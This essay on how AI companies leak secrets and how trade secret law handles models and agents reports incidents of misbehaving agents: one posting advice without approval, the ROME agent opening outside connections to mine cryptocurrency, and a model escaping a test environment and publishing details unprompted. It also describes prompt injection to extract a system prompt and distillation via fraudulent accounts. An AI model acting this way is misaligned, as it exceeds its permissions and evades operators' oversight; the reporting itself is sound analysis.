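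An earlier case was closer to an ordinary theft. In October 2022 NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures, said that someone had broken into its code repositories. The weights of its image model were soon circulating online.

No leading developer appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of its best closed model's weights. This is mildly reassuring, since many governments and companies would like to have them, but all three leaks became public because somebody shared the files, which a spy would not do. A theft would also do more for the thief now than in 2023, because LLaMA was useful to researchers but couldn't do their jobs, and today's leading models can do a large part of a research staff's work.

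### Documents taken from the inside

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. By the government's count, he took more than 1,000 files. The files described the chips and software that Google uses to train AI models, including the systems that make thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. During this time, Ding was also working with Chinese technology companies and founding one of his own.

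Google found out about the theft in late 2023, after learning that Ding had presented himself at a Beijing investor event as the head of a start-up. The FBI arrested him in March 2024. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The law allows up to 15 years in prison for each espionage count and 10 for each theft count.

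A thousand files in a year is about three a day, which would hardly stand out in a busy engineer's records. Ding needed some information about Google's hardware for his job, so a need-to-know rule would have reduced what he could take but not stopped him altogether. His lawyer argued at trial that Google had left the documents open to thousands of employees. The jury still convicted him, but if the lawyer's description was right, a shorter access list could have substantially limited what he took.

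In early 2023 an outsider got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work. The intruder took details about the design of the company's technology but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board that April. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because they thought the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government and because no customer data had been stolen. The New York Times reported the intrusion in July 2024.

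A staff forum is a bad place for a training recipe, because an intruder needs only one employee's access to read what everyone has posted. Separate forums for each project would have limited the loss, although some employees probably learned something useful from other teams on the shared forum.

Some leaks are accidents. In March 2026 Anthropic published about half a million lines of source code for Claude Code, its coding agent, along with a routine software update. Outsiders noticed within hours and copied the code widely. Anthropic blamed human error and said the release had exposed no customer data or passwords. The code contained no model weights, but it revealed how Anthropic turns a model into an agent, including how the agent handles tools and memory. A need-to-know rule wouldn't have prevented this, because whoever prepares a release needs access to the code.

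### The recording device at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was hidden with toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. On October 9, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. The allegations have not yet been tested at trial.

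According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), people often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Alfozan had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 but was not authorised to enter the room or join meetings there. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* describes him as an engineer on a product team.

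OpenAI thinks somebody installed the recorder on about September 28. The room had no camera then, but cameras elsewhere showed Alfozan nearby about six times that month, as ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports. The company then put a camera in the room, and prosecutors say it filmed him going in and looking behind the television on October 5. Some later reports say this footage shows him planting the device, which can't be right, because staff had found it five days earlier. Also on October 5, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), security staff opened a bag he had allegedly left in another room and found his wallet, his identification and a similar recorder.

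OpenAI said it used its own AI models to study the recording device and work out who had planted it. It fired Alfozan and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. It also said it had evidence that he planned to hide recorders elsewhere in the building, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026).

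Prosecutors say that before the recorder appeared, Alfozan used a "productivity tool" to make many inquiries about OpenAI's building addresses, meeting rooms, room capacities and calendars. Public accounts of the complaint don't say whether the tool used AI, but AI assistants excel at this kind of work, so the allegation is especially relevant to companies that give every employee one. Addresses, room sizes and calendars may each be harmless, but together they can show where the most important conversations take place and when the room will be empty. Governments classify some collections of harmless facts for the same reason, a practice called classification by compilation.

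A monitor could look for unusual combinations, such as repeated questions about rooms that the employee never books, but it would also flag people who organise events. The tool's records may be more useful to investigators afterwards, who would have had no list of Alfozan's questions if he had walked around the building taking notes instead of asking the tool.

A company's own records wouldn't cover everything, though. Prosecutors also accuse Alfozan of using his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to build and operate a recorder, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

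Prosecutors have added to their claims since the arrest. They say they found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Many involve what may be trade secrets. Prosecutors also say he uploaded files to the storage service Dropbox and photographed confidential files, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026).

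If these dates are right, the recorder in the television can't have made most of the recordings, because it was there for only about two days. Somebody must have used another device, or the same one earlier, and OpenAI may not have noticed for weeks.

Prosecutors also found AI-generated transcripts of some recordings, which they say Alfozan had sorted by date and content, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). Recordings of fifty one-hour meetings would take more than a working week to play back. At 150 words a minute, their transcripts would total about 450,000 words, which software could search for "training cost" in a moment. In the past, a spy would have needed helpers or a lot of time to go through that many recordings.

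Alfozan's defence disputes the broader suspicions against him. His lawyer's first public reply was that Alfozan had come to the country with a dream (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’*). In November the defence said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence to support the theory" that he was stealing trade secrets, and none that he was an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to presume their investigation was complete.

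The alleged Saudi connection has so far mattered mainly for bail. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse at first kept Alfozan in jail, partly because the Saudi government had offered to pay whatever bail the court set. Alfozan also had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for October 12. On November 24, Tse allowed his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said, as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

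The next day, prosecutors asked the court to send Alfozan back to jail, citing his communications with Saudi officials. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a judge would hear the request on December 3. His lawyer says Alfozan is complying with the terms of his release. Jury selection is due to begin on January 20.

Researchers told DiMolfetta and Croxton (*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, 2026) that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access. The conference room was already off limits to Alfozan, so if the allegations are true, OpenAI had the right rule for the room but failed to enforce it. Tighter limits on what he could look up might still have made the alleged bugging harder to plan.

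### Copying a model through its answers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distillation, which means training their own models on Claude's answers. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By its count, MiniMax made more than 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek about 150,000. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through IP addresses, payment and technical details, and information from other companies.

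OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to the US Congress that month. Google said it had detected a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the reasoning of its Gemini models, but did not name a company.

The three companies that Anthropic accused did not immediately reply to reporters. In response to an earlier accusation, DeepSeek said in 2025 that it had not deliberately trained its R1 model on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that the web pages it trained on contained some AI-written text. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's figures, because only Anthropic has the account records. The case looks much stronger against MiniMax than against DeepSeek, because a company could plausibly send 150,000 questions to a rival's model just to compare it with its own, though it would have less reason to use false accounts.

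If each exchange was about 1,000 tokens long, the three companies together collected about 16 billion tokens. That is about a thousandth of what a large model is trained on in the first stage, but a large amount for the later stage, when the model learns particular skills. Anthropic said the campaigns concentrated on skills such as coding and tool use, so the alleged copiers wanted the skills that make a model useful as a researcher.

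Need-to-know rules can't stop paying customers from collecting answers, but a company can decide what data to use to train the model it sells. Suppose it trained that model on internal records, and one answer in a million revealed part of a training recipe. An ordinary customer would almost certainly never see such an answer. A campaign of 16 million exchanges would collect about 16 of them, though the people running it might not notice them. That is a strong reason to follow RAND's advice and keep any model trained on the company's research inside the company.

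### Agents that went where they shouldn't

The clearest case of an AI agent exposing information inside a company happened at Meta. In March 2026 The Information reported that a Meta employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum and a colleague had used an AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer without the colleague's approval. The employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for about two hours engineers could see large amounts of company and user data they had no permission to view. Meta confirmed the incident and said nobody had mishandled user data.

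The agent gave bad advice, and a person with the power to change permissions acted on it. The agent itself didn't read anyone's secrets or pass them on, so an access check on it would have allowed everything it did. A second person reviewing the permission change would have been more likely to catch the mistake.

Researchers connected with Alibaba reported that, during training, an agent called ROME opened a connection to an outside computer and used some of the company's hardware to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had asked it to do either. The company's firewall issued alerts. The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, and only later matched the alerts to the times when the agent had been active. It then tightened the agent's training environment. The researchers reported no loss of secrets, though the same connection could have carried them.

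In April 2026, Anthropic reported that a researcher had asked an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to try to escape a closed test environment and send a message, and it did. Without being asked, the model then posted details of how it had escaped on several obscure but public websites, apparently to demonstrate its success. The escape was part of the test, so it is weak evidence of how often an agent would attempt one unprompted. The posts are more worrying for secrecy because the model chose to publish sensitive information.

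Other incidents involved outside organisations. Nextgov, the publication that DiMolfetta and Croxton write for, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an education website. OpenAI had said its models may have targeted government sites. Both agencies publish much of their data, so "accessed" could mean anything from reading a public table to something much more serious. It is harder to find an innocent explanation for the attempted hack. The incident on the Pentagon network also partly fits this category, although the agent was working for a contractor and a person had given it access.

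### What need-to-know would have stopped

The table shows, for each case, whether a working need-to-know rule would have prevented the loss and whether an AI agent played a part.

| Case | What left or became exposed | Whose access | Would need-to-know have stopped it? | Role of an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Weights and code | An intruder's | Probably not | None known |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | Somebody with a copy | No, Meta had approved the recipients | None known |
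| Mistral, 2024 | Weights | A customer's employee | Only by excluding that employee | None known |
| Ding, 2022–2023 | Hardware and software designs | An employee's | Partly | None known |
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Discussions of research | An intruder's | Partly, with smaller forums | None known |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Source code | Release staff's | No | The agent's own code leaked |
| OpenAI recorder, 2026 (alleged) | Conversations | An employee's | A rule existed, but the room was not secure | AI allegedly helped with research and transcripts |
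| Distillation, 2026 (alleged) | Skills, through answers | Customers' | No | Rivals allegedly copied its skills |
| Meta, 2026 | Company and user data, internally | Engineers' | A rule existed, until someone changed the permissions | It gave the bad advice |
| ROME, 2026 report | Computing power | The agent's | No, it needed limits on connections | It acted unprompted |
| Mythos Preview test, 2026 | Details of its escape | The agent's | No, it needed those details for the test | It posted them unprompted |

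A need-to-know rule would clearly have helped in only two cases, Ding and the OpenAI forum. Both involved research knowledge, which the rule is meant to protect, and it would have reduced the loss without preventing it. The right safeguard against the weight leaks was control over the files, and against the ROME incident it was a block on outgoing connections. A company that relied only on access lists would have been vulnerable to most of these failures.

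None of these cases involves an agent that carries one team's secret to another team and reveals it by answering honestly, which is the danger the speech team's question began with. Meta's incident comes closest, because an agent's answer led to engineers seeing data they shouldn't have, but the data didn't travel through the agent. There is also no public case of many copies of one model leaking different secrets because of a shared flaw. This lack of cases is little reassurance, because companies have used agents on this scale for only a year or so, and an honest answer that reveals too much is one of the kinds of leak least likely to reach a newspaper.

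### The leaks nobody reports

A leak becomes public only if somebody notices it and discloses it. Google took about 19 months to discover what Ding had begun in May 2022, and did so only after he had publicly promoted his start-up. In another dispute, OpenAI alleges that a former employee sent more than 100 confidential files about an unreleased device to personal accounts before returning to Apple. Apple says it could not find any of OpenAI's confidential information, and the court has made no findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Employee Sent Over 100 Confidential Files* (2026). OpenAI says it learned of the files through an investigation prompted by Apple's lawsuit against it, so the alleged transfer might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

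The way cases come to light also distorts the picture of who leaks. Suppose that in one year 10 leaks end with somebody posting the material online and 100 end with a rival quietly using it. If outsiders learn of all 10 public leaks and two of the quiet ones, they will conclude that five in six leaks end up online, when the true share is one in eleven.

Companies have little legal duty to tell the public about these incidents. Firms listed on US stock exchanges must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, but OpenAI was private when an intruder read its internal forum, and it decided for itself whom to tell. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report certain serious incidents, but it covers a theft of weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. The European Union's code of practice covers stolen weights whether or not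 anyone is hurt. Those reports go to regulators, not to the public.

Companies also have reasons to disclose some incidents. A company that accuses a foreign rival of distillation may win sympathy from lawmakers who can restrict that rival, and one that reports an agent's escape from a test shows that it is candid and its model is capable. Nobody gains anything similar by announcing that a customer's employee, a careless manager or an in-house assistant gave away a training recipe, so leaks of small secrets by trusted people and ordinary tools are probably the most under-reported.

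## How trade secret law treats copied models and agents

A company that discovers a leak can sue. In the United States, it would usually do so under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which allows civil cases in federal court. The Act also gives companies a reason to limit access internally, because a court will consider what the owner did to protect the secret before anyone took it. Lawmakers and judges developed these rules with people in mind, and people take secrets either in documents or in their memories. A model that has learned a secret is somewhat like a document and somewhat like a person's memory.

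### What the owner has to prove

The Act covers almost any kind of information, however its owner stores it, according to the text on GovInfo, the US government's publication site. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret. The information must also be valuable because others who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. The data-ordering recipe would probably qualify, since it cuts training costs by a fifth, the team has published nothing, and the company keeps an access list.

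The owner must then show that someone misappropriated the secret, either by acquiring it when they knew or had reason to know that it came through improper means, or by using or disclosing it without consent in certain circumstances, such as in breach of a duty of secrecy. Under the U.S. Code (2021), improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and espionage. They do not include reverse engineering or independent derivation, so a rival whose agents find the recipe by themselves may use it.

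The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, is similar but goes further against products.

| Question | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| How secret must it be? | Others who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily discover it | People who normally deal with such information don't generally know it or have easy access to it |
| What must the owner do? | Take reasonable measures | Take reasonable steps under the circumstances |
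| May a rival study a product it bought? | Yes | Yes, unless a valid legal duty forbids it |
| What about products made with a stolen secret? | The owner must show that someone acquired, used or disclosed the secret | Selling goods that benefit significantly from the secret is unlawful if the seller knew or should have known |

Whether a model counts as "goods" is unsettled. If it does, a European owner could act against a rival that sells a model trained with the stolen recipe.

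### What a departing employee may keep

Employees may take their general skill and knowledge to a new job, even if their old employer paid for them to learn it. A member of the eight-person training team could use everything she has learned about why training runs fail, but not the recipe, even if she took no files. In *Ed Nowogroski Insurance v. Rucker* (1999), Washington State's supreme court held that a client list can be a trade secret even if a former employee has memorised it rather than taken a written copy.

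An engineer's skill can be hard to separate from her former employer's secrets. Suppose she now tries easy examples first on every new problem because that has always worked for her. She might sincerely consider this a skill she gained from experience, while her former employer considers it part of its secret recipe.

Some courts have protected trade secrets by delaying an employee's move to a competitor. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a manager who knew PepsiCo's pricing and marketing plans left for Quaker, which made the rival drink Gatorade. A federal appeals court upheld an order that kept him from starting the job for about five months. The court doubted his candour, but its main reason was that he could hardly make decisions for Quaker without drawing on those plans. Lawyers call this reasoning the inevitable-disclosure doctrine.

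California rejects the inevitable disclosure doctrine. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, explains that the state's court of appeal refused to adopt it in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002). The court thought the doctrine would turn an ordinary employment agreement into a promise not to compete. California law makes most such promises void, with exceptions mainly for people who sell a business. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act also stops judges from restricting someone's new job merely because of what the person knows.

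OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, which generally doesn't enforce noncompete agreements, so their researchers can usually leave and join a rival immediately. This is a strong argument for need-to-know rules, which limit what researchers know when they leave.

### xAI against Li and OpenAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, tested these rules after a series of departures to OpenAI in the summer of 2025. It sued one engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account. Li denies wrongdoing. Federal prosecutors were also investigating him, so he invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. Judge Rita Lin ruled that he had to sit for questioning but could invoke the right question by question. The case was still pending in June 2026.

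In September 2025, xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, had copied its code while they were negotiating with OpenAI, and that the same recruiter had contacted several employees over the encrypted app Signal. Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because xAI gave no facts suggesting that OpenAI had encouraged the copying or received any of the code. Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* reports that xAI's lawyers had argued they couldn't get such evidence until OpenAI handed over its records.

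The court refused xAI a six-month extension to strengthen its claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. The new complaint, filed in March, focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. On June 15 Lin dismissed it with prejudice, so xAI can't file the claim again. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) quotes her concern that a ruling for xAI might expose employers to liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work".

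xAI's early success against Li also weakened its case against OpenAI. It had obtained an order that kept him out of generative AI work at any competitor until it confirmed that he no longer had its files. OpenAI then withdrew his job offer. Because Li never started work there, xAI had no basis for claiming that OpenAI had used anything he took.

Lin's rulings don't bind other judges, but they are consistent with earlier California cases. A company isn't liable merely because it hired someone who took secrets. The former employer must connect the new employer to the secret, which is difficult if the secret is a sentence that someone could pass on in conversation.

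### When skill sits in a file

Judges let employees keep their skills when they leave, partly because nobody can separate those skills from the person and partly because people have to earn a living. Neither reason applies to a model. Its skills are in its weights, along with everything else it has learned, and a company can own, copy, lock away or delete the weight file.

The owner may not need to separate the model's skill from the secrets it contains. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction for criminal cases, notes that a compilation or combination of information can qualify as a trade secret. A file of a trillion weights that nobody outside the company has seen looks like a good example, even if most of its contents are common knowledge.

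As agents take over research, more of a company's know-how moves from people who may leave into files that it owns. Suppose an engineer has spent ten years learning to diagnose failed training runs, and the company fine-tunes an agent on the records of her work. When she resigns, she takes her skill with her, but the company still has a copy of it in the agent. This puts the company in a stronger position than it had when only people held the know-how, though the advantage may not last. If she can teach a publicly sold model most of what she knows in a month, her new employer will soon have a similar agent, and California law protects her right to do this.

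A model is also easier to question than a person. Li could refuse to answer, but neither a model nor a company has a right to silence. A court's expert could ask a copy of the model 10,000 questions and reset it after each one, though this would find only what questioning can elicit.

### An engineer takes her agent to a rival

Suppose an engineer on the training team copies an adapter, a small file of extra weights that the company fine-tuned on the team's notes. At her new employer, she loads it onto a compatible base model that anyone can download. Her agent begins suggesting improvements on the first day.

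The case against the engineer is strong. The adapter was secret and valuable, and she copied it in breach of her confidentiality agreement. Courts have long treated taking files like this as misappropriation, and a jury convicted the Google engineer Linwei Ding for something similar. She might argue that the adapter contains mostly her own working habits. That argument should fail as a defense to taking the file, because the company made the adapter and she can earn a living without it. But this is an inference, because courts developed the general-skill rule for people.

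Her new employer is using a stolen secret if it runs the adapter on its own servers and knows where the file came from. If she instead runs the adapter on her own laptop and brings only the answers to work, the employer can say that it never received the file. This defence would be weaker than OpenAI's, because she has started the job and an employer can be liable for what its staff do as part of their work. The employer should also have questions about an engineer who suddenly does the work of 20 people.

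The employer's customers are probably not liable for misappropriating the trade secret. In *Silvaco Data Systems v. Intel* (2010), the California Court of Appeal held that running a finished program doesn't by itself use the secret source code behind it, just as eating a pie doesn't use the recipe. By the same reasoning, people who use a model aren't using the secret training recipe that produced it, though no court seems to have applied the case to a model's weights.

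### A company lets every agent read everything

In the second case, a company lets all its agents read all its documents. One agent writes to a chip supplier to reduce an order and quotes the data-ordering recipe to explain why. The supplier forwards the message to a rival, and the company sues.

The rival will argue that the company failed to take reasonable measures to protect its secrets, but courts don't require these measures to be perfect. In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), a federal appeals court weighed the benefits of precautions against their burdens, since extreme precautions would make a business less productive. Ding's jury also convicted him despite his lawyer's argument that access at Google was lax.

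No such ruling covers a company whose agents can read everything, but the cost-benefit test suggests how a court might reason. Keeping a researcher away from a file can slow her work for weeks, while keeping an agent away may take only a change of settings. If protection has become that easy, going without it is harder to defend. For comparison, xAI said in its complaint that it limited access to its model code to a small group, required extra checks at login, restricted transfers of data out and monitored unusual downloads.

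Who can get answers from the agents probably matters more than how many instances there are. A thousand agents that serve only eight cleared people expose the recipe to those eight, while one agent that serves the whole company exposes it to everyone there. If that agent also writes to suppliers, it exposes the recipe to outsiders who may not have agreed to keep it secret. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that an owner who discloses a secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the property right. A court might be more forgiving of a single accidental email, but the company would be depending on the court's leniency.

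Even if the recipe is still a trade secret, the rival may have a defence. Under the Act, someone who acquires a secret by accident or mistake is liable for using it only if they learned, or should have learned, of the mistake before materially changing their position. If the company warns the rival the next morning, the rival may not go on to use the recipe. If the rival has already begun a $600 million training run based on it, the warning may come too late. The company might have had weeks to give that warning when people had to read the message, discuss it and plan a project, but an agent could start using the recipe within an hour.

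It is also unclear who "knew" about the secret if only the rival's agent read the email. Liability under the Act depends on what a person knew or had reason to know, and a company counts as a person. A court would probably ask what the rival's staff should have noticed, and the agent's logs could make it harder for the rival to claim ignorance, though this is also an inference.

### One model serves two competitors

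Two car makers hire the same AI vendor to help them design batteries. The vendor's agent reads the first client's test results and later works for the second client.

If each instance of the vendor's agent loses its context after a job and nothing goes into shared memory or the weights, the second client gets none of the first client's information. If the vendor keeps notes and the agent uses them for the second client, this is ordinary misappropriation, much as it would be for a human consultant, because the vendor received the first client's results under a duty to limit their use and used them without consent. The second client is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, where the advice came from.

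Fine-tuning makes this case much less clear. Suppose the vendor trains its model on the first client's projects, and the model becomes better at designing batteries in general. The vendor would argue that it can use the improved model for the next client, just as a human consultant could lawfully use general skill gained on an earlier job. The first client would reply that the rule exists to protect people's livelihoods, and that the vendor could have left the client's documents out of training. The client's argument seems better, but no court has clearly decided the question.

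The contract between the client and the vendor may decide the matter first. If the client agreed to let the vendor train on its data, it consented to at least some later use, and a court might also doubt that the client protected its secrets. Mayer Brown's *Trade Secrets Emerge as Path for Cos. to Protect AI Works* quotes lawyers who recommend confidentiality terms, restricted access and monitoring for AI systems, and who say the choice of training data is key.

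### Proving that a rival used a secret

In all three cases, the owner has to show what happened inside another company. When a salesperson takes a client list, the clients start getting calls from the new employer, but a stolen training recipe leaves no such trace in a finished model. Beck Reed Riden notes that even the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have admitted they can't fully explain how their models work.

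Courts have accepted indirect evidence in similar disputes. In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD* (2015), a judge let a case proceed because the two companies' products had identical bugs. A company might plant a harmless mistake in its confidential notes to get this kind of evidence. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), a former chief executive of WeRide, a self-driving car company, had started a competitor. The competitor demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after another employee left WeRide. WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed the technology independently in that time, and the court ordered a preliminary injunction.

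If a company can run a thousand copies of an AI researcher and do a year's work in ten weeks, its rapid progress is much weaker evidence that it used a rival's secrets. Copyable researchers could also help an innocent company defend itself. Software firms sometimes use a "clean room", where programmers who have never seen a competitor's code write their own version. An AI instance that has never been shown the secret would suit this work well, because a complete log would let a judge see everything it read. But the log wouldn't help if the secret was already in the model's weights.

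A defendant could go further and argue that if a publicly sold model finds the recipe in an afternoon from published papers, the recipe is no longer a trade secret, because anyone could readily discover it by proper means. This argument should get stronger as models improve, and it would leave the law protecting mainly what can't be worked out by reasoning, such as customer data and the results of expensive experiments.

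### Secrets that come out in answers

In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors, sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, in Massachusetts. According to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025), OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had impersonated a medical provider in Florida to gain access, then carried out dozens of prompt injection attacks, which are inputs written to make a model do something its operator doesn't want. Pathway was allegedly trying to get the system prompt, the hidden instructions that tell the model how to behave.

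The defendants in OpenEvidence's litigation argued that the system prompt wasn't secret, because they had simply asked the assistant for it, as any member of the public could. According to Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*, OpenEvidence responded by dropping its trade secret claim, so the court never decided whether prompt injection counts as improper means.

The related suits also ended without an answer. OpenEvidence withdrew the Pathway case in October 2025 after a competitor, Doximity, bought Pathway. OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations in its existing suit against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). It settled a third suit, against Veracity Health, that autumn. *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the last dispute, with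 Doximity, had also been settled.

The law professor Eric Goldman told Bloomberg Law, in *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit*, that "improper" and "readily ascertainable" can mean different things in different contexts. Impersonating a doctor to get hidden instructions looks improper, since the Act lists misrepresentation as an improper means, but a real doctor who receives them after asking an honest question has probably done nothing wrong.

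The same reasoning should worry an AI developer that trains its public model on internal research. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) lists the meaning of "readily ascertainable" among the questions the OpenEvidence dispute left open. If ordinary customers can get the training recipe by asking the model, the developer may lose both the secret and the right to sue over it.

### Is distillation lawful reverse engineering?

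A company that distils a rival's model studies a product by using it, which is roughly reverse engineering. Every US state's trade secret law permits reverse engineering, according to *C. Reverse Engineering* (2017), part of an American Bar Association handbook. But AI developers usually make customers promise not to train competing models on the answers they get. It is unsettled whether breaking that promise turns lawful study into misappropriation, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*.

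The closest precedent is probably *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020). The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. A federal appeals court held that collecting so many could amount to misappropriating the database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote.

In the distillation campaigns that Anthropic alleged, each account made roughly 670 exchanges on average. That is unremarkable for a paying customer, so volume may be less persuasive than it was in *Compulife*. The allegation that the accounts were fraudulent may matter more, since opening accounts fraudulently would be misrepresentation.

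It is also harder to say which secret the copier took. The bot's owners obtained a large part of a database, whereas a company that distils Claude gets a model with different weights and doesn't learn Anthropic's training methods. It gains ability, which Anthropic openly sells. The trade secret claim would be stronger if the copier tricked the model into revealing reasoning that its developer hides. Otherwise, a developer may do better to sue for breach of contract, although a contract binds only those who agreed to it and may be hard to enforce abroad.

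### What a court can do once copies exist

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), which Lin signed on September 2, required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for up to 14 days so that examiners could find and delete xAI's information. He also had to list every place he had kept it. The order barred him from deleting anything himself, because that could destroy evidence, and from using copies, derivatives or anything made from the files.

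A model trained on stolen files seems to be a derivative in this sense, though the order doesn't mention models. There is some precedent for making a company delete a model. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, reached a settlement requiring the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition models built from users' photos. Because this was a settlement in a privacy case, it shows that such an order is workable, but not that a judge would impose one over a trade secret.

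Li's restrictions at work would have ended once xAI confirmed that the files were gone, regardless of what he remembered. With an agent, the company could also delete the agent's notes and context, so a deletion order can achieve far more against an agent than against a person. Such an order works best when a few known parties hold every copy. If there are 50 copies and examiners have a 99% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, there is still about a 39% chance that they miss at least one, which could then be used to make more.

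An injunction also generally binds only the people in the case and those who work with them, so it would not restrain strangers who downloaded the weights from a message board, as people did with Meta's LLaMA. A court can still order the original leaker to pay damages, though the weights would remain public.

If a rival has used a stolen recipe to train its model, a court can't have the recipe removed from the finished weights, because it affected how the whole model learned. The judge would have to choose between destroying the model, keeping it off the market for a time and awarding money. Suppose the training run cost $600 million but would have cost $750 million without the recipe, so the rival gained $150 million. The Act lets a court award that gain, plus up to twice that amount if the theft was wilful and malicious, for a maximum of $450 million. Destroying the model would cost the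 rival at least $600 million and could also disrupt its customers, so many judges would probably prefer to award money.

Courts often limit the length of injunctions to the thief's head start, meaning the time it would have taken to discover the secret lawfully. For the recipe, that might be a few months. xAI's suit against OpenAI ended after about nine months, before xAI could inspect OpenAI's systems, so a rival could easily use up its head start before a judge ruled on whether the head start existed.
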